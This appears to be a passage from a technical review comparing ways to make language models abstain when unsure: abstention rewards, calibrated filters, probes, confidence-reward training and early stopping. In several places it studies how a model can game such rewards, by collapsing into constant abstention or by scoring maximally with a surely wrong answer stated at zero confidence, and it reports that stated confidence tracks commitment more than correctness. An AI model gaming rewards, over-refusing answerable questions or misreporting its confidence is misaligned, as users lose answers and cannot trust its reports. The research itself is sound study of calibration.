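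Even a very high fixed reward for abstaining doesn't always make a model collapse into constant abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reply a reward of 1 if it contradicted nothing in a set of retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a correct answer, and a model that only maximised this reward could abstain every time without losing any. Their Qwen3-8B model still kept answering. Its rate of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and its accuracy held up when the prompt told it to guess. They used a KL penalty and stopped training if the score on any of their general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so longer training might have caused a collapse that stopping early prevented.

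### Other rewards that vary by question

Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with a simple query-specific version. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. On unknown questions, abstaining earned +1 and anything else earned −1. The other questions kept TruthRL's usual rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

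This change lowered the Llama model's average score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. The score fell on all four question sets. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

The result is weaker evidence against query-specific rewards than it looks, because the change should have had little effect under GRPO. A group of rollouts on an unknown question will usually contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so raising the refusal reward from 0 to +1 leaves the advantages unchanged. The new reward matters only when the model correctly answers a supposedly unknown question, and it then penalizes that answer. The lower score could come from these penalties or from ordinary variation between runs.

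Adding the same labels to a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7. This gain makes sense because abstentions and wrong answers would otherwise have earned the same reward. The fixed ternary reward still did much better than this binary reward, with or without the labels.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about dated events and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining only if the accompanying text contained no valid answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 20% more of the unanswerable questions than a version trained only on examples. These labels depend on the question and its text rather than the model's success rate, so they avoid the problem of outdated estimates. But the model gets no reward for declining an answerable question that it would get wrong.

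Methods that estimate the success rate during training have a mixed record against fixed rewards. KARL beat them on only one of two models, and the gains that Pan and colleagues report for TIAR may be noise. Scoring BAPO's 3-billion-parameter agent by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones reverses the ranking that Liu and colleagues prefer. A fixed refusal reward of 0.5 scores 14.3, restricting that reward to groups with no correct answer scores 10.8, and the full method scores 6.4. The full method produces many more correct answers, but it increases wrong answers by even more.

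AWA-RL seems to have no published replication. The closest outside test of a reward that adapts to each question is Junwei Zhang and colleagues' test of UCPO, which did worse than TruthRL when they compared both with the same separate classifier. UCPO's behaviour also varied oddly between question sets. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthRL at a reward of 0 answered 51% of the NaturalQuestions items and 20% of the PopQA items, while UCPO answered 15% of the NaturalQuestions items and 37% of the PopQA items. On PopQA, 61% of UCPO's answers were wrong, compared with 29% of TruthRL's.

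## Can a fixed cutoff on the model's confidence do the job instead?

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question, a separate step estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the system replies "I don't know" when that estimate falls below a cutoff. The stakes determine the cutoff, as in Chow's rule.

The cutoff applies only after the model has produced its answer, so a developer can change it at any time, or use a stricter one for medical questions, without retraining. With AWA-RL, changing the courage factor requires training a new model. The confidence estimate can also reflect everything the model found during the attempt. With a cutoff of 0.5, the search agent in the earlier example would give its answer if it had seen the newspaper notice and abstain if it hadn't, whatever the question's prior success rate.

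The estimate has to rank right answers above wrong ones, which is enough for withholding the least reliable 30% of answers. If the cutoff is based on the stakes, the estimate also has to be calibrated.

### A selector trained on the model's own answers

Terven and colleagues tried both filtering and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. For their simplest filter, they asked the original model whether its proposed answer was true and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". Without calibration, this filter let through far too many wrong answers. Averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then used 500 other questions with reference answers to convert the scores into realistic probabilities. With the calibrated filter, the model answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of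 those answers were wrong.

Their learned selector uses a better score. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and the researchers labelled all 8,000 as right or wrong by exact matching. They then added a small set of extra parameters to a copy of the model and trained them to predict the label from the question and the answer. After calibration on the same 500 questions, the selector answered 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of its answers wrong. As a control, the researchers used the same labels only to rescale the original score. This did no better than the calibrated filter, so extra labels alone don't explain the gain.

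The two cutoffs gave quite different results:

| Questions and cutoff | Filter: answered | Filter: wrong among answers | Selector: answered | Selector: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At 0.65, the selector answered about as many TriviaQA questions as the filter and made fewer mistakes. Nearly all the increase in coverage came at 0.85, where the filter released only two of 2,000 answers.

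On NQ-Open, the selector made too many mistakes at both cutoffs and did worse than a system that always abstains, which scores 0. The selector averaged −0.012 points per question, and the filter averaged −0.031. Correcting some of the grading errors raised the selector's average to −0.004, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

Both methods used the calibration from TriviaQA unchanged. The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, so a few hundred labelled NQ-Open questions might have been enough to correct its probabilities. Terven and colleagues did not test this.

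Their reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive. They trained four versions with three random seeds each, to compare groups of four with groups of eight, one threshold per question with three, and a constant penalty with one that matched the stated threshold. Groups of eight, three thresholds per question, and the matching penalty did better on average, but the direction varied between seeds, and all three differences could have been due to chance.

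The best version scored 0.009 points per TriviaQA question, below the filter's 0.024 and the selector's 0.042. The threshold in its prompt also had little effect. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the selector. These runs used only 504 training questions each, so longer training might have worked better. Each took about two hours, compared with roughly 40 minutes to train a selector.

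### Training for accuracy before filtering

Abstention training can improve a model's answers, while a filter can only withhold them. Junwei Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing TruthRL with filters on the original model at the same coverage. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers vary. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain. It made fewer errors because training had also improved its answers.

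Their method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), first trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It then filters the answers with a probe, which is fitted to estimate whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations at the end of that answer. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong when each filter let through as many answers as the method in the first column gave. The shares are averages over three models and three sets of factual questions.

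| Abstention training | Wrong among its answers | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward of 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The probe beat R-Tuning and UCPO even on the original model, but it needed accuracy training to match TruthRL. Its advantage after that training is small and uneven. TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three refusal rewards. It was about 5 percentage points better on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, and 0.3 points worse on the other two models.

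This comparison tests only ranking. The researchers released just enough of the highest-ranked answers in the test set to match each trained model's coverage, so the results don't show whether a cutoff of 0.8 chosen in advance would have produced 80% precision. They also trained and tested on questions from the same dataset each time, which is easier than testing on a different domain.

A developer could combine the two approaches by filtering the answers of a model trained to abstain. On Qwen3-8B, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes gave fewer errors than TAPS at low coverage. But the filter can't recover an answer that the model declined to give.

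### Training the model to report its confidence

Training only for correctness can make a model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model this way on HotpotQA, its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Their alternative, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model state a confidence *s* after each answer and subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between *s* and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). This is the same reward that Wu and colleagues reached by averaging over users' possible cutoffs, so the model does best by stating its true confidence.

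Damani and colleagues removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the HotpotQA questions, so that low confidence would be justified on those questions. They also tested the model on six other question sets. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
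|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration on HotpotQA was excellent, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, too much for a cutoff based on the stakes to be reliable. The model also used extra computation to reason about its uncertainty. Telling it to skip this step shortened the average HotpotQA response from 249 tokens to 113 but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

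Che and colleagues recommend similar training as a way to avoid collapse into constant abstention. Because the model answers every question, it always receives a reward that depends on its answer, and this learning signal can't disappear as it does when a model stops answering. They give correctness an adjustable weight α:

score = α × correctness + 1 − (*s* − correctness)²

If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model honestly reports *q* as its confidence, the average score is 1 + (α − 1) × *q* + *q*². This shows why the weight matters:

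| Weight α | Average score, *q* = 0 | Average score, *q* = 0.3 | Average score, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.71 |

With no weight on correctness, the model can get the maximum score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. A weight of 1 makes a better answer score higher, except when the model reports a confidence of 0. In that case, a correct answer and a wrong one both score exactly 1. Any weight above 1 removes this tie. With a weight of 2, a correct answer reported with a confidence of 0 scores 2, while a wrong one still scores 1.

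RLCR uses the same score with a weight of 1, apart from a constant. Damani and colleagues prove that this weight is enough for the model to score best by giving its most accurate answer with honest confidence. Che and colleagues object that, during training, the incentive to improve is close to zero on questions the model almost always gets wrong. RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA suggests that this did little harm there. A larger weight is still a sensible precaution, since it doesn't change which confidence earns the highest score.

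Che and colleagues tested a weight of 2 on the mixture of easy and hard questions that had made Qwen2.5 stop answering. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The model got more than 90% of the questions in that test right, yet its initial coverage was low and it still withheld about a fifth of its answers after training. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

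In these experiments, a probe read the model's confidence from its activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, rather than from a confidence stated in words. This works for short factual questions, but a search agent would need an estimate that accounts for what its searches found.

### Stopping partway through an attempt

Filtering answers after the model has finished them protects the user but saves no computation. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) instead apply a fixed cutoff throughout the model's reasoning. After each token, a small probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the model stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below the cutoff. To train the probe, the researchers let the model finish each attempt and labelled every point in it by whether the final answer was correct.

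*Knowing When to Quit* compares this method, which checks continuously during the reasoning, with others that decide from the question alone or at one fixed point in the reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% of its answers right without abstaining. When each method abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right with the continuous check, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 43% right without abstaining, and at the same abstention rate it reached 91% with the continuous check and 75% with the best alternative. The paper's ICML 2026 summary mentions nearly doubled accuracy on the hardest problems, which describes the Phi-3 result but not the Qwen one.

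When it abstained on 10% of the problems, the method saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone, and this rose to 92–95% when it abstained on 90%. The main comparison did not include a filter on finished answers, which would have had more evidence, so it's unclear how much precision the method lost by stopping early.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, their rule does at least as well as deciding from the question alone or never abstaining. It can do worse than a later check if an attempt can recover from a low estimate, as a search often does. The agent in the newspaper example has a 0.47 chance of success before it searches. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would stop at once and earn 0.50, but searching first and then deciding would earn 0.68 on average. A search agent should continue if the next search could change its decision, unless that search's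 cost exceeds its expected gain.

Davidov and colleagues also propose letting the reward for abstaining vary during an attempt, because a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. The threshold would then vary with the model's progress through an attempt, whereas AWA-RL's varies with the model's record before training.

### What stated confidence measures

Users of many commercial models can't see internal probabilities, so they have to rely on the confidence the model states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what this confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions and stated how confident they were, without knowing what would follow. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain.

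Kumaran measured how often a model's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, and how often it was higher for an answer the model later gave than for one it withheld. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later answer better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, calibrated token probabilities showed no reliable gap, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68).

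Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but predicted correctness no better than chance. A cutoff on stated confidence may therefore follow the model's own inclination to answer without catching many of its mistakes. A cutoff would have been almost useless for Gemma 4, which stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

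Token probabilities don't solve the problem for models that reason at length. In four of the seven comparisons available for such models, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did, probably because the probability of the final answer captures little of the uncertainty in the reasoning before it. Training may help more. Training with RLCR raised the ranking score of stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.54 in the base model to 0.69. Kumaran did not test models trained this way.

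### Query-specific rewards and fixed cutoffs compared

A fixed cutoff takes much less compute to adjust. Training the fine-tuned search agent with five courage factors took five runs of about 400,000 rollouts each, or 2 million in total. A single agent trained for accuracy could cover a similar range of abstention rates with different cutoffs. The filter would add a few thousand labelled attempts, judging by the 8,000 answers and 500 calibration questions that Terven and colleagues used.

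A filter has to score every answer, a step that a model that has learned to abstain doesn't need. A probe adds almost no computation, but a selector has to reread both the question and the answer. Semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers, which for a search agent could mean ten more rounds of searching.

A search agent with a filter also completes the whole attempt, up to 20 turns in AWA-RL's setup, before the system withholds its answer. An agent trained to abstain can stop earlier, although it usually has to search before it can detect that the evidence is missing. Checking confidence during the search, or predicting success before it starts, could reduce the computation that filtering uses, but either might stop an attempt that would have succeeded.

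Both approaches need reference answers. AWA-RL uses them to measure prior success rates and to assign rewards. A filter needs them for calibration and usually for training its estimator. Accuracy training also needs them, so a filter saves a lot of labelling only if the model already answers well enough without more training.

Both approaches also have trouble with new kinds of questions, but a filter is easier to fix because a change of questions seems to harm ranking less than calibration. In the mathematics experiments, a probe trained on school problems worked nearly as well on competition problems as a probe trained on competition problems. A developer with a small labelled sample of the new questions can recalibrate a filter in minutes, while a model with a learned abstention rule would need further training.

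No published study seems to have compared AWA-RL with a confidence cutoff on the same agent. The closest evidence is the comparison of UCPO with TAPS, which favoured the filter but used questions that the models answered from memory. Terven and colleagues did not base rewards on each question's success rate in their experiments.

AWA-RL's published results show how accurate a filter would have to be. To match AWA-RL with γ at 0.2, a filter on the fine-tuned agent trained with a refusal reward of 0 would have to withhold 18 answers per 100 questions, and only 2.3 of those could be correct. About 87% of the withheld answers would have to be wrong, compared with 44% if the filter chose at random. In tests by Junwei Zhang and colleagues, between 72% and 92% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, depending on the model and the question set. This makes the target look achievable,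 but those models were not search agents, and the share depends partly on how often a model is wrong overall.
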